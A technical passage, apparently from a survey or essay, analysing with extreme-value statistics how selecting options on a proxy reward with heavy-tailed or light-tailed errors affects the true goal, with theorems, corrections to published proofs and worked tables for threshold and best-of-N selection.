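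χ and χ̄ describe only how often the goal exceeds a threshold that rises with the proxy's. Anyone using the selected answers also needs to know the goal's value when it falls below that threshold, and how much value each rank represents.

### The goal given an extreme proxy score

*A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values* (2004) models the whole distribution of one variable given that another is extreme. Heffernan and Tawn developed the model for measurements of five air pollutants in Leeds, where high ozone coincides with high nitrogen dioxide in summer but not in winter. Earlier methods assumed that all the variables become large at the same rate, so they couldn't estimate the probability of events in which only one pollutant is extreme.

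The model starts by transforming each variable so that its upper tail is exponential with rate 1. On this scale, the cutoff for the top fraction α is close to ln(1/α), or 13.8 for the top millionth. Let y_U and y_V be the transformed proxy and goal. For positively associated variables, the model states that when y_U is large,

y_V = c · y_U + (y_U)^d · Z,

where Z is a random residual that no longer depends on y_U. The coefficient c, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a typical goal rises with the proxy, and d, which is below 1, sets how the spread around it changes. The theory doesn't restrict the shape of Z, so Heffernan and Tawn estimate it directly from the data.

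Asymptotically dependent variables typically have c = 1 and d = 0, so the goal rises as fast as the proxy. Independent variables have c = 0 and d = 0. Normal variables with a positive correlation ρ have c = ρ², d = 1/2 and a normal residual. For ρ = 0.9, an option at the cutoff for the top millionth by proxy typically has y_V = 0.81 × 13.8 = 11.2, or about one in 72,000 by goal. This is an approximation, and the exact median is about one in 106,000. The option usually misses the top millionth by goal, hence χ = 0, but it is still extraordinarily good. If the proxy is a normal goal plus an independent power-law error, c = 0 and the typical top-scoring option is ordinary by goal.

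The model separates the two cases that χ does not distinguish, but it describes typical goals, and the expected goal can behave differently. *Model-based inference of conditional extreme value distributions with hydrological applications* (2018) derives the conditional mean on the transformed scale, c · y + y^d · μ, where μ is the mean of Z. Finding the expected goal requires converting back to the goal's own units before averaging, and in those units a few enormous values can affect the average. If the error has tail index 4 and the goal 4.5, the error has the heavier tail, so c = 0 and the typical selected goal is ordinary. But the rare options with huge goals still raise the average without limit. For independent power laws, this happens whenever the goal's index exceeds the error's by less than 1.

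Heffernan and Tawn condition on an exact value of the extreme variable. *Limit laws for random vectors with an extreme component* gives the approach a firmer mathematical basis by conditioning on the variable exceeding a threshold, as threshold selection does. Convergence to the limit can be very slow, particularly for normal variables, so Heffernan and Tawn fit the model above a range of high thresholds and check that the estimates are stable over the range they need, rather than trying to find the limiting values of c and d.

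### Measuring tail dependence for a real proxy

Suppose someone carefully evaluates 10,000 answers. Only ten are in the top 0.1% by proxy. With a normal proxy and a correlation of 0.9, about four of those ten would also be in the top 0.1% by goal. With a proxy that has χ = 0.63, about six would be. Ten answers are too few to distinguish the two proxies, which is why Malevergne and Sornette call the estimation of χ "a strenuous task". Smoothing the data doesn't help, because a smooth estimate of the copula automatically has χ = 0, and choosing a family of copulas in advance often determines the answer before any data are considered. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a model overestimates χ̄ for some copulas even though it describes the data accurately at finite levels.

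For stocks, Malevergne and Sornette calculated χ from the factor model, using estimates of the tails of the market return and the noise, instead of counting joint extremes. They then compared it with how often stocks had extreme losses on the days of the market's ten largest losses between 1962 and 2000. The agreement was good, apart from a bias that they attribute to the October 1987 crash. Doing the same for a reward model would require evidence about the tail of the goal, and the goal is expensive to measure.

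Few papers appear to apply tail dependence directly to proxy rewards, and the results above apply standard statistics to U = V + X. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy by its ordinary correlation with the true reward under the base policy, the behaviour before optimization. By design, this definition allows the two to diverge arbitrarily in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, so it places little constraint on the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi come closer by analysing two forms of dependence between goal and error and stressing that this dependence matters. Elsewhere in machine learning, *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) uses the Heffernan–Tawn model to generate data under rare conditions, but not to study rewards.

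The table compares the limits of the measures as the selected fraction α goes to zero. The base correlation is 0.9 in every row except the third, where it is zero. The errors are independent of the goal except in the two jointly Student-t rows. The correlations in the table are computed among options selected on the proxy. Malevergne and Sornette select on the factor, which here is the goal, so they give 1 instead of 0.82 for the independent Student-t case.

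| Goal and error | Correlation within the selected group | χ | χ̄ | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Rises without limit |
| Goal and proxy jointly Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1 | Rises without limit |
| The same, with base correlation 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | Stays at the base average |
| Independent Student-t, both ν = 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 | Rises without limit |
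| Exponential goal, normal error | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | Rises without limit |
| Power-law goal (a = 4), normal error | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rises without limit |
| Power-law goal (a = 4.5), power-law error (a = 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | Rises without limit |
| Power-law goal (a = 6), power-law error (a = 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Returns to the base average |
| Normal goal, power-law error (a = 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns to the base average |

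## Independent errors: what an extreme proxy score says about the goal

Suppose an option has a proxy score of 10, while goal values and errors are independent and usually no larger than 1 or 2. It could be an ordinary option with an error of 10, or a good option with a goal value of 5 and an error of 5. Most options with that score will have whichever combination is more probable.

If goal and error are both standard normal, the density of each at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). A score of 10 that comes entirely from error then has a density proportional to e^(−50), while an even split of 5 and 5 has a density proportional to e^(−25), so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. Suppose instead that the goal is still normal but the error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which is a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1. A score of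 10 that comes entirely from error is then about 18,000 times as likely as the even split, and nearly all the options that score 10 have an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studied when a large sum of two independent draws from the same distribution of non-negative values comes mostly from one draw and when it splits evenly. Under a mild condition, the first draw's share of the sum tends to 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, as the sum grows if the logarithm of the density eventually curves upward (is convex). Under the same condition, the share tends to 1/2 if the logarithm eventually curves downward (is concave). Gamma distributions, with densities proportional to x^(k−1)e^(−x), don't meet the condition, and the share has the same spread-out distribution however large the sum is.

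Heavy tails and upward curvature usually occur together, but not always. Lehtomaa's counterexample is a density proportional to e^(−x−√x), which is light-tailed even though its large sums come from one large draw.

The same principle holds for sums of many subexponential draws. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) proves that when such a sum is unusually large, one draw accounts for the excess and the others keep their unconditional distribution. If the error X is the large draw in U = V + X, the goal V keeps its base distribution.

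### When the error has the heavier tail

Goal and error usually have different distributions, so results about identical draws don't settle what happens to the goal. Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem for threshold selection that covers this case. It has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

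Under these conditions, raising the cutoff t increases the selected options' proxy scores without limit, but their average goal value, E[V | U ≥ t], returns to E[V], the average over all options.

The last condition requires the goal's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. A normally distributed goal with a lognormal or power-law error satisfies it, and so does any bounded goal with a subexponential error. If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the goal's tail index must exceed the error's by more than 1. The error doesn't need a finite mean.

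The proof starts by writing the expected goal as a weighted average. An option with goal value v clears the cutoff if its error exceeds t − v, so

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) w(v) dv / ∫ f(v) w(v) dv, with w(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t),

where f is the density of the goal. If the weight w(v) were 1 everywhere, the right-hand side would be the base mean. Kwa and colleagues show that the departures from 1 stop mattering, by splitting the possible goal values into four ranges. The boundaries depend on a function h(t) that goes to infinity, but so slowly that P(X > t − h(t)) and P(X > t) become nearly equal. Such a function exists for every subexponential error. It doesn't exist for an exponential error, because moving the cutoff by h multiplies an exponential tail by e^(μh), which grows with h.

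For example, suppose the error has tail x^(−4) and the goal has tail x^(−6), with t = 10,000 and h(t) = √t = 100.

Almost all options have goal values between −h(t) and h(t). The weights in this range lie between 0.96 and 1.04, so selection barely changes the distribution of the goal there. These weights all approach 1 as t grows.

Options with goal values below −h(t) need an error even larger than t, so their weights are below 1. Because the goal has a finite mean, values this far out contribute less and less to the average as h(t) grows.

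**Goal values above t − h(t).** An option in this range can clear the cutoff with an ordinary error, so its weight is very large, up to 1/P(X > t). In the example, however, only about one selected option in 100 million has a goal value near 10,000 or above, and these options raise the average by about 0.0001. Their contribution to the average is roughly t · P(V > t)/P(X > t). The factor of t comes from the size of the goal value, and it is why the fourth condition requires more than a lighter tail.

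**Goal values between h(t) and t − h(t).** Here both the goal and the error must exceed h(t). Sums of subexponential variables rarely become large this way, so the range should contribute little, but the published argument has a gap. It replaces v with its upper limit t and relies on a lemma that the probability of this joint event is negligible compared with P(X > t)/t. The lemma is false in general. If h(t) is t^(0.1), which the proof permits for these power laws, the goal exceeds h(t) with probability t^(−0.6), and the joint probability is at least t^(−0.6) · P(X > t), which is much larger than P(X > t)/t when t is large.

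Keeping v inside the integral repairs the proof, so the theorem holds as stated. Multiplying the goal's density by v gives a distribution whose tail is, up to a constant, t · P(V > t) + ∫ P(V > x) dx, with the integral running from t to infinity. The fourth condition makes both terms negligible compared with P(X > t). The reweighted goal therefore still has a lighter tail than the error, and the contribution of this range vanishes by the standard result for subexponential variables.

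Under independence, a return to the base mean is also the worst possible result. Among options with error x, selection keeps those with V ≥ t − x, and removing the low values of V can't reduce its average. Averaging over x gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V] for every cutoff t. "Catastrophic Goodhart" therefore means losing everything that selection had gained, and selecting on the proxy can do worse on average than picking at random only if the error depends on the goal. This loss may be harmless if the base distribution consists of mediocre answers, but much less so if people were relying on selection to remove dangerous ones.

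Bayesian statisticians knew a version of this result decades earlier, in a setting where it is useful. They model a measurement as an unknown quantity plus an error, just as the proxy is the goal plus an error. According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, Bruno de Finetti first observed the effect in 1961, and Dennis Lindley suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make estimates more robust to outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid established conditions under which an estimate ignores an outlier. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs for cases ranging from one measurement of one quantity to models with many unknown quantities and scales. They add that these results fall far short of covering the complicated models that statisticians routinely use.

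An optimizer searches the options for the most extreme reading and acts on it, whereas a statistician wants to discount a faulty reading and rely on the others. If the most extreme reading should be ignored, the search has found nothing of value.

### When the error has a very light tail

The second theorem of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions for the opposite outcome. Suppose that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

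P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases. Normal and bounded errors satisfy the condition on X. For a bounded error, the ratio becomes 0/0 beyond the bound, but the conclusion still follows because a high score then requires a high goal value. The goal's tail can have any shape, so the expected goal value keeps rising even if the goal has a much lighter tail than the error.

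The proof compares two groups of options, those with V < c and those with V > c + 1, for any chosen level c. An option in the lower group needs an error above t − c to clear the cutoff, whereas an error above t − c − 1 is enough for any option in the upper group. Among the selected options, the size of the lower group relative to the upper one is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

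The second factor doesn't depend on t, and it is finite because the goal has no upper bound. Under the condition on the error, the first factor goes to zero as t grows. For a standard normal goal and error with c = 2, the second factor is 724. The whole bound is 0.35 at t = 10 and 0.000017 at t = 20, so at t = 20 almost no selected option has a goal value below 2. The few selected options below c can't lower the average much, because independence keeps their mean at or above the mean of all options below c. The limit of the expected goal is therefore at least c, and since c was arbitrary, the expected goal grows without bound.

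The condition is slightly stronger than requiring the tail to fall faster than every exponential, because it also rules out long flat stretches. However quickly its probabilities shrink, an error that takes only the values 0, 100, 200 and so on violates the condition, because the tail doesn't change between those values. This restriction isn't essential, since the proof also works with a fixed step of 101 instead of 1.

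Exponential tails fall between the two theorems. An exponential error with rate μ is light-tailed, but P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at e^(−μ) instead of going to zero. The Laplace distribution, with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), has an exponential tail on each side. If a standard normal goal v has an independent Laplace error, selecting above a high cutoff reweights the goal's density by e^(v/b), which shifts its mean from 0 to 1/b. With a base correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, b is 0.34, and the expected goal levels off at 2.92 standard deviations. With normal errors and the same base correlation, the expected goal exceeds that level once selection is stricter than the top 0.15%. An unbounded goal and a light-tailed error therefore don't guarantee unlimited gains under threshold selection.

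### Bounded goals: three possible limits

Many goals have a maximum. A program can't do better than pass its tests, and an answer to an arithmetic problem can't be better than correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a single formula for such bounded goals that covers normal, exponential and heavy-tailed errors.

They assume that the error is independent of the goal and has a positive density p(x) everywhere. The formula depends on how steeply this density falls, measured by the slope of its negative logarithm,

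ψ(x) = −d/dx ln p(x).

Suppose that this slope approaches a limit λ as x grows, where λ may be zero or infinite. The expected goal at an extreme proxy score is then

lim E[V | U = u] = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The right-hand side is the mean of the goal after multiplying its base distribution by e^(λv) and rescaling, an operation called exponential tilting. A larger λ gives more weight to high goal values.

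The derivation uses Bayes' rule. Among options with score u, the density of goal value v is proportional to its base density times p(u − v), the density of the error that would make up the difference. Dividing by p(u), which is the same for every v, turns the second factor into

p(u − v) / p(u) = exp(∫ ψ(x) dx), with the integral running from u − v to u.

The goal is bounded, so this interval has limited length, and when u is large ψ is close to λ throughout it. The factor therefore approaches e^(λv). An extra unit of goal value makes an extra unit of error unnecessary, and λ is the saving in log probability. The result depends on λ in three ways:

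- **λ is infinite.** For normal errors with variance σ², ψ(x) = x/σ² grows without limit. Only the highest goal values remain plausible at an extreme score, and the expected goal approaches its maximum. (This case also requires that goal values arbitrarily close to the maximum occur with positive probability.)
- **λ is positive and finite.** For Laplace errors, ψ(x) = 1/b for every positive x. The expected goal levels off above the base mean but below the maximum. Logistic errors behave in the same way.
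- **λ is zero.** For a Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, ψ(x) is close to (ν + 1)/x when x is large. Replacing error with goal value saves almost nothing, so an extreme score gives no information about the goal, and the expected goal returns to the base mean. Pareto and lognormal errors also have this limit.

The theorem conditions on an exact score, but the limits are the same for threshold selection and best-of-N, which both concentrate on ever higher scores. The formula gives the value at the top rank of the calibration curve Q, which is the expected goal at each proxy rank.

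λ is also the limiting slope of −ln P(X > x), which makes it possible to estimate from data. If the goal is simply whether an answer is correct, every incorrect answer has V = 0 and its score is pure error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above x. In the far tail, this plot becomes steeper and steeper if λ is infinite, straight if λ is positive and finite, and flatter and flatter if λ is zero.

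The limit doesn't determine whether the expected goal rises or falls on the way there. Gui and colleagues prove that the expected goal never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of the goal, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. The same property favours even splits in Lehtomaa's analysis. Normal and Laplace errors have this property, but Student-t errors don't.

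A decreasing ψ, which Gui and colleagues describe as a sign of heavy tails, can also occur with light-tailed errors. Lehtomaa's density e^(−x−√x) is an example, with ψ(x) = 1 + 1/(2√x), which falls towards 1. If the goal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected goal falls as the score rises, from 0.88 at a score of 1 to 0.77 at a score of 5, and then towards 0.73. Even the highest scores still indicate better options than a random draw, for which the expected goal is 0.5.

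### A worked example with a goal of 0 or 1

Suppose an answer is correct (V = 1) or incorrect (V = 0) with equal probability, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.45 in each of the following cases. A correct answer scores u if its error is u − 1, and an incorrect one does if its error is u. The odds that an answer with score u is correct are therefore p(u − 1)/p(u), where p is the probability density of the error.

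With normal errors, the odds that an answer with score u is correct are e^(u − 1/2). The probability is 0.82 at a score of 2, 0.989 at a score of 5 and 0.99993 at a score of 10.

A Laplace error with a standard deviation of 1 has b = 1/√2. The odds that an answer is correct are then e^√2, or 4.1, at every score of 1 or more, so an answer that scores 100 has the same 0.80 probability of being correct as one that scores 1.

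For the Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, the odds are

[(1 + u²) / (1 + (u − 1)²)]².

The probability of a correct answer peaks at 0.87 when the score is 1.6, then falls to 0.86 at a score of 2, 0.70 at 5, 0.60 at 10 and 0.51 at 100.

A score of 10 is not equally common under the three distributions, so a fair comparison keeps the same fraction of answers under each. If we keep the answers that score at least u, the share that are correct is P(X ≥ u − 1) / [P(X ≥ u − 1) + P(X ≥ u)].

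| Selected fraction α | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top 20% | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.854 |
| Top 10% | 0.869 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Top 1% | 0.948 | 0.804 | 0.729 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.975 | 0.804 | 0.621 |
| Top millionth | 0.995 | 0.804 | 0.513 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.804 | 0.500 |

Under mild selection, the proxy with heavy-tailed error gives the best results. For a given variance, a Student-t distribution produces more very large errors than a normal distribution, but also more small ones. Its errors exceed 1 in absolute value 18% of the time, compared with 32% for normal errors. Someone who tested all three proxies by keeping the top 20% of answers would therefore choose the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails under strong selection.

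Halving the errors' standard deviation raises the Laplace plateau from 0.804 to 0.944. In the Student-t case, it raises the peak and delays the decline that follows, but the limit stays at 0.5.

A small proportion of heavy-tailed errors is enough to change the limit. Suppose an error is normal with probability 1 − η and comes from a Student-t distribution with probability η. Gui and colleagues prove that λ is then zero for every positive η, because the rare heavy-tailed errors eventually account for nearly all the extreme scores. They also show that this contamination changes the expected goal under best-of-N by at most Nη times the range of the goal. If η is one in a million and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the change at N = 1,000 is at most 0.001. An experiment with up to 1,000 samples would therefore show the rising curve of a normal error, even though the expected goal must eventually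 return to its base mean. No finite experiment can rule out a later decline without an assumption about the errors beyond its range.

### When both tails are heavy

If the goal is unbounded and heavy-tailed, an extreme score may come from an extreme goal value as easily as from an extreme error. The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies when the error's tail is heavier by more than a factor of t. When the goal's tail is heavier by that much, swapping V and X in the theorem shows that the expected error returns to its base mean, so the expected goal makes up the rest of the proxy score and grows with it.

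Goals and errors with similar tails lie between these two cases. The two theorems don't always cover them, and the outcome can depend on the exact shapes of the tails. Suppose the goal and error have the same type of tail, but the goal is half as large as the error at any given level of rarity. With power-law tails, a fixed share of the top-scoring options still score highly because of the goal, as the calculation of χ showed, so the expected goal keeps growing in proportion to the proxy. For tails of the form e^(−√x), which are also heavy, the ratio of the goal's tail to the error's is e^(−0.41√x). This ratio falls faster than any power of x, so the theorem applies and the expected goal returns to its base mean.

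Kwa and colleagues simulated several such combinations with best-of-N, for N from 1 to 65,536. They drew the goal from a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. With normal errors, the average goal of the winning option rose throughout the range. They then paired each goal distribution with three other kinds of error, all with a standard deviation of 1. These were Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, Student-t with 5, and lognormal. In five of these six combinations, the average goal rose and then began to decline at an N of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, a Student-t goal with a 5-degree Student-t error, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has a tail index of 1/2 and an infinite mean, the average goal never rose significantly above its base mean of zero.

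Kwa and colleagues describe the results for two heavy tails as consistent with their theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover the decline with a Student-t goal and lognormal error. The goal has a power-law tail with index 10, which is eventually heavier than any lognormal tail, so in the limit the expected goal grows without bound instead of returning to its base mean. If the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 1 before rescaling, the expected goal starts to rise again only after more than 10³⁰ draws. At any feasible N, it behaves as if the error had the heavier tail.

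## How fast the correlation decays and where gains turn into losses

Limit results describe infinitely strong selection, but a real optimizer might keep the top 1% of options or pick the best of 100. At that strength, selecting on a proxy that eventually fails may still improve the true objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how the correlation between proxy and goal changes as selection gets stronger, assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the goal.

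They describe a power law by the exponent of its density, which is one more than the tail index a used here. They also misplace some factors of √12, which arise because a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, not 1. The formulas and figures below use the correct variance.

### Exponential errors: a correlation of exactly zero

Suppose the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with rate λ. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so errors larger than x exceed x by 1/λ on average, for any x ≥ 0.

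When the proxy cutoff is 1 or higher, no option clears it on its goal value alone. An option with a goal value of 0.2 needs 0.7 more error to clear the cutoff than an option with 0.9, so fewer such options clear it. But among the options that do, the amount by which the score exceeds the cutoff has the same distribution at every goal value. Within the selected group, score and goal value are therefore independent, and their correlation is exactly zero.

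The correlation vanishes once the selected fraction α is at most (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. Selecting a smaller fraction leaves the expected goal at 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ. With a base correlation of 0.99, this happens at the top 4.1%, and the expected goal stays at 0.959, compared with 0.5 for a random option. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless but harmless. The strong version, in which the correlation becomes negative, requires a heavier tail.

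### Power-law errors: why the correlation turns negative

When errors follow a power law, those larger than x exceed it by x/(a − 1) on average, so the average excess grows in proportion to x.

Take a = 4 and a cutoff of 10. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors above 10 average 13.3. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and errors above 9 average 12, for a total score of 13. Among the selected options, the worse one therefore has the higher score on average. In general, if the cutoff m is high enough that every option needs more than the smallest possible error,

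E[U | U ≥ m, V = v] = m + (m − v)/(a − 1),

which falls as the goal value v rises. The covariance between goal and score in the selected group is the variance of the goal in that group multiplied by −1/(a − 1).

As selection becomes stronger, the scores spread out without limit while the goal values stay between 0 and 1, so the correlation returns to zero from below. With ε² again the variance of the error divided by that of the goal,

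ρ_α ~ −α^(1/a) / ((a − 1)ε).

For a = 4, dividing α by 16 halves the size of the correlation. The correlation shrinks much faster here than under normal errors, where halving it requires raising α to the fourth power.

The correlation turns negative even for a proxy that looks nearly perfect at first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let ε go to zero and set the cutoff at the lowest point where the formula above applies. The correlation within the selected group then tends to −1/(a − 1) if a is above 3, and to −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))) if a is between 2 and 3. The lowest value, −1/2, occurs near a = 3. At the same cutoff, the expected goal still approaches its maximum of 1, because the errors are so small that even the selected options the proxy overrates most are mostly excellent.

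The table compares three kinds of error for a uniform goal and a base correlation of 0.99. The last column gives the correlation within the selected group for the power-law error.

| Selected fraction α | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, exponential error | Expected goal, power-law error (a = 4) | Correlation, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
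| Top 14% | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.36 |
| Top 4% | 0.965 | 0.959 | 0.959 | −0.28 |
| Top 1% | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.940 | −0.28 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.959 | 0.880 | −0.24 |
| Top millionth | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.616 | −0.07 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.959 | 0.500 | 0 |

The three proxies are equally good to three decimal places when selecting the top 14%, but at the top millionth, one is almost perfect and another loses more than three-quarters of the possible gain from selection.

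With power-law errors, the correlation turns negative at about the top 9%, but the expected goal keeps rising until about the top 4%. This order is no accident. The covariance within the selected group satisfies

Cov(V, U | U ≥ m) = ∫ P(U ≥ t | U ≥ m) · (E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V | U ≥ m]) dt,

with the integral running from m to infinity. Each term compares the expected goal at a stricter cutoff t with the expected goal at the current cutoff m. The covariance is negative if stricter cutoffs would lower the expected goal on a weighted average. When the expected goal is at its peak, every stricter cutoff lowers it, so the covariance must already be negative. A negative correlation thus warns of losses from much stronger selection, and a slightly stricter cutoff may still help.

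Majka and El-Mhamdi later redefined weak and strong Goodhart's law in terms of the expected goal. The law is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one. Independent errors can't meet the 2025 definition of strong, because they never take the expected goal below its base mean.

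### When should selection stop?

Based on these results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang recommend against selecting a fraction smaller than about α = ε when errors may follow a power law. For a base correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least roughly half of all options, and for 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

At the same base correlation of 0.99, the rule for normal errors allows selecting one option in 50 billion. Changing only the shape of the error distribution moves the recommended stopping point by a factor of about 7 billion, so the base correlation alone is a poor guide to how far a proxy can be trusted.

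In the example above, the rule is too cautious for maximizing the expected goal. It stops at the top 14%, where the expected goal is 0.924, but the expected goal peaks at 0.959 when selecting the top 4% and doesn't fall back to 0.924 until about the top 0.5%. Part of the discrepancy comes from the misplaced √12. With the correct variance, the cutoff at which El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the negative correlation corresponds to the top 2.9%.

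But stopping at 14% loses only 0.035 of expected goal here, while selecting the top 0.01% gives 0.791 and loses 0.168. Someone who doesn't know the shape of the error therefore has reason to stop early. They still need to know ε, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge is hard to estimate when nobody can measure the goal.

### Goals with power-law tails

The rule does worse when the goal follows a power law too, because many extreme scores then come from extreme goal values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang divide this case into three regimes, according to whether the goal's tail index g is below the error's index a, between a and a + 2, or above a + 2. They state that the correlation is negative throughout the middle regime, but their proof covers only its upper half. In the lower half, the constant in their formula has the opposite sign, so the table splits the middle regime into two rows.

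| Goal's tail index g | Correlation within the selected group | Size of the correlation | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a | Rises to 1 | Close to 1 | Rises without limit |
| Between a and a + 1 | Falls to 0 from above | Proportional to α^((g − a)/(2a)) | Rises without limit |
| Between a + 1 and a + 2 | Returns to 0 from below | Proportional to α^((g − a)/(2a)) | Returns to the base mean |
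| Above a + 2 | Returns to 0 from below | Proportional to α^(1/a) | Returns to the base mean |

With this correction, the correlation changes sign at g = a + 1, the same boundary as for the expected goal. Rare options with huge goal values keep the correlation positive below this boundary, but above it the overshoot of large errors outweighs them and makes it negative.

Harm can begin very late in these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal has tail index 6, the error has tail index 2.5, and ε is 1/256. The stopping rule would keep the top 1 in 256. They report that a strong Goodhart effect appears only around the top 1 in 4 million, a cutoff some 16,000 times stricter. The distributions in their example imply that it starts even later. At 1 in 4 million, fewer than one selected option in 10,000 scores high because of a large error, and the correlation turns negative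 only near the top 1 in a trillion, which is further than anyone sampling options at random would get.

### A second rise under log-normal errors?

For a uniform goal with log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang couldn't derive a formula, so they computed the expected goal numerically. With ε = 1/16, it never fell, but its growth slowed and then sped up. With ε = 1/4, it rose, fell, and then rose to a new high, and with ε = 1/2 the dip was more pronounced. They compare this rise, fall and second rise to "double descent" in machine learning, where a model's error falls, rises and falls again. They present the pattern as an open question and warn that very small numbers made some of the results noisy.

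The second rise may not exist, and if it does, it can't last, because with log-normal errors the expected value of a bounded goal returns to its base mean. Gui and colleagues show that the expected goal at a given score can fall only if ψ, the slope of the error's negative log density, decreases somewhere among the errors that could produce that score. For a log-normal error, ψ rises to a single peak and then declines. When ε = 1/4, the peak is at an error of about 2.6, so the expected goal can't fall at scores below 2.6 or rise at scores above 3.6. A fall and a second rise would both have to occur between those two scores.

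Rounding is a more likely explanation. The published calculation finds the probability of a large error by subtracting a number very close to 1/2 from 1/2. In standard computer precision, the result rounds to zero once the true probability is below roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Options with low goal values need the largest errors to clear a cutoff, so they drop out of the calculation first, which raises the average goal value of the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang got similar results when they repeated the calculation with 10,000 evenly spaced goal values, but that check wouldn't reveal the problem if it used the same subtraction.

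### How quickly best-of-N loses its gains

Gui and colleagues calculated how fast the expected goal under best-of-N approaches its limit when the goal is bounded. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, whose tail index is also ν, the remaining gain over a random option is approximately

(ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V) / s_N,

where a single error exceeds s_N with probability 1/N. The gamma function Γ contributes only a factor between 0.88 and 1 when ν is at least 1.

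At a high score s, the slope ψ is close to (ν + 1)/s, so the expected goal is about (ν + 1)Var(V)/s above its base mean. The highest score among N draws is typically near s_N, which grows as N^(1/ν), so the gain shrinks as N^(−1/ν).

Suppose half of all answers are correct and the errors follow a standard Student-t distribution with ν = 3. The winner among N answers is then correct about 66% of the time at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues found that the approximation overstates the gain at N = 100, where the true gain is 0.81 times the prediction, but is nearly exact by N = 100,000.

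Halving the remaining gain takes about 2^ν times as many samples, which is a factor of 8 for ν = 3 and about a billion for ν = 30. The gain therefore shrinks sooner with heavier tails. A proxy with ν = 30 can have the same limit as one with ν = 3 but decline too slowly for anyone to notice. With lighter, exponential tails, best-of-N approaches its plateau geometrically in N. With normal errors and a goal of 0 or 1, the remaining chance of a wrong answer shrinks more slowly than any power of N, so each further improvement takes many more samples.

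### Where the losses become visible

Gui and colleagues bound the effect of rare heavy-tailed errors, and a similar bound holds for any fault confined to the top-ranked options. At least one of N draws lands in the top fraction δ of scores with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. If two calibration curves differ only in that top fraction, the expected goal values they imply under best-of-N differ by at most this probability times the range of the goal.

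For a fault in the top 0.1% of scores, the probability is 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The fault rarely affects the results until N approaches 1/δ (here 1,000), and then it soon affects most of them. The bound doesn't depend on what the fault is or how the errors are distributed.

For Student-t errors with scale σ, the slope ψ increases up to an error of σ√ν and decreases beyond it. Higher scores are therefore increasingly good evidence of a high goal value up to about that point, after which the evidence weakens. When the errors are large compared with the range of the goal, the best N, beyond which losses begin, is roughly 1/P(T > √ν), where T has a standard Student-t distribution. This gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5. Gui and colleagues compared these estimates with exact calculations for a goal of 0 or 1, which gave 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

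The estimate doesn't depend on σ, the scale of the errors. Tripling errors that are already large lowers the peak but barely changes the N at which it occurs. The estimate no longer applies when the errors are small compared with the range of the goal. An error must then be unusually large to lift a poor option above the best ones, so the peak occurs at a larger N.

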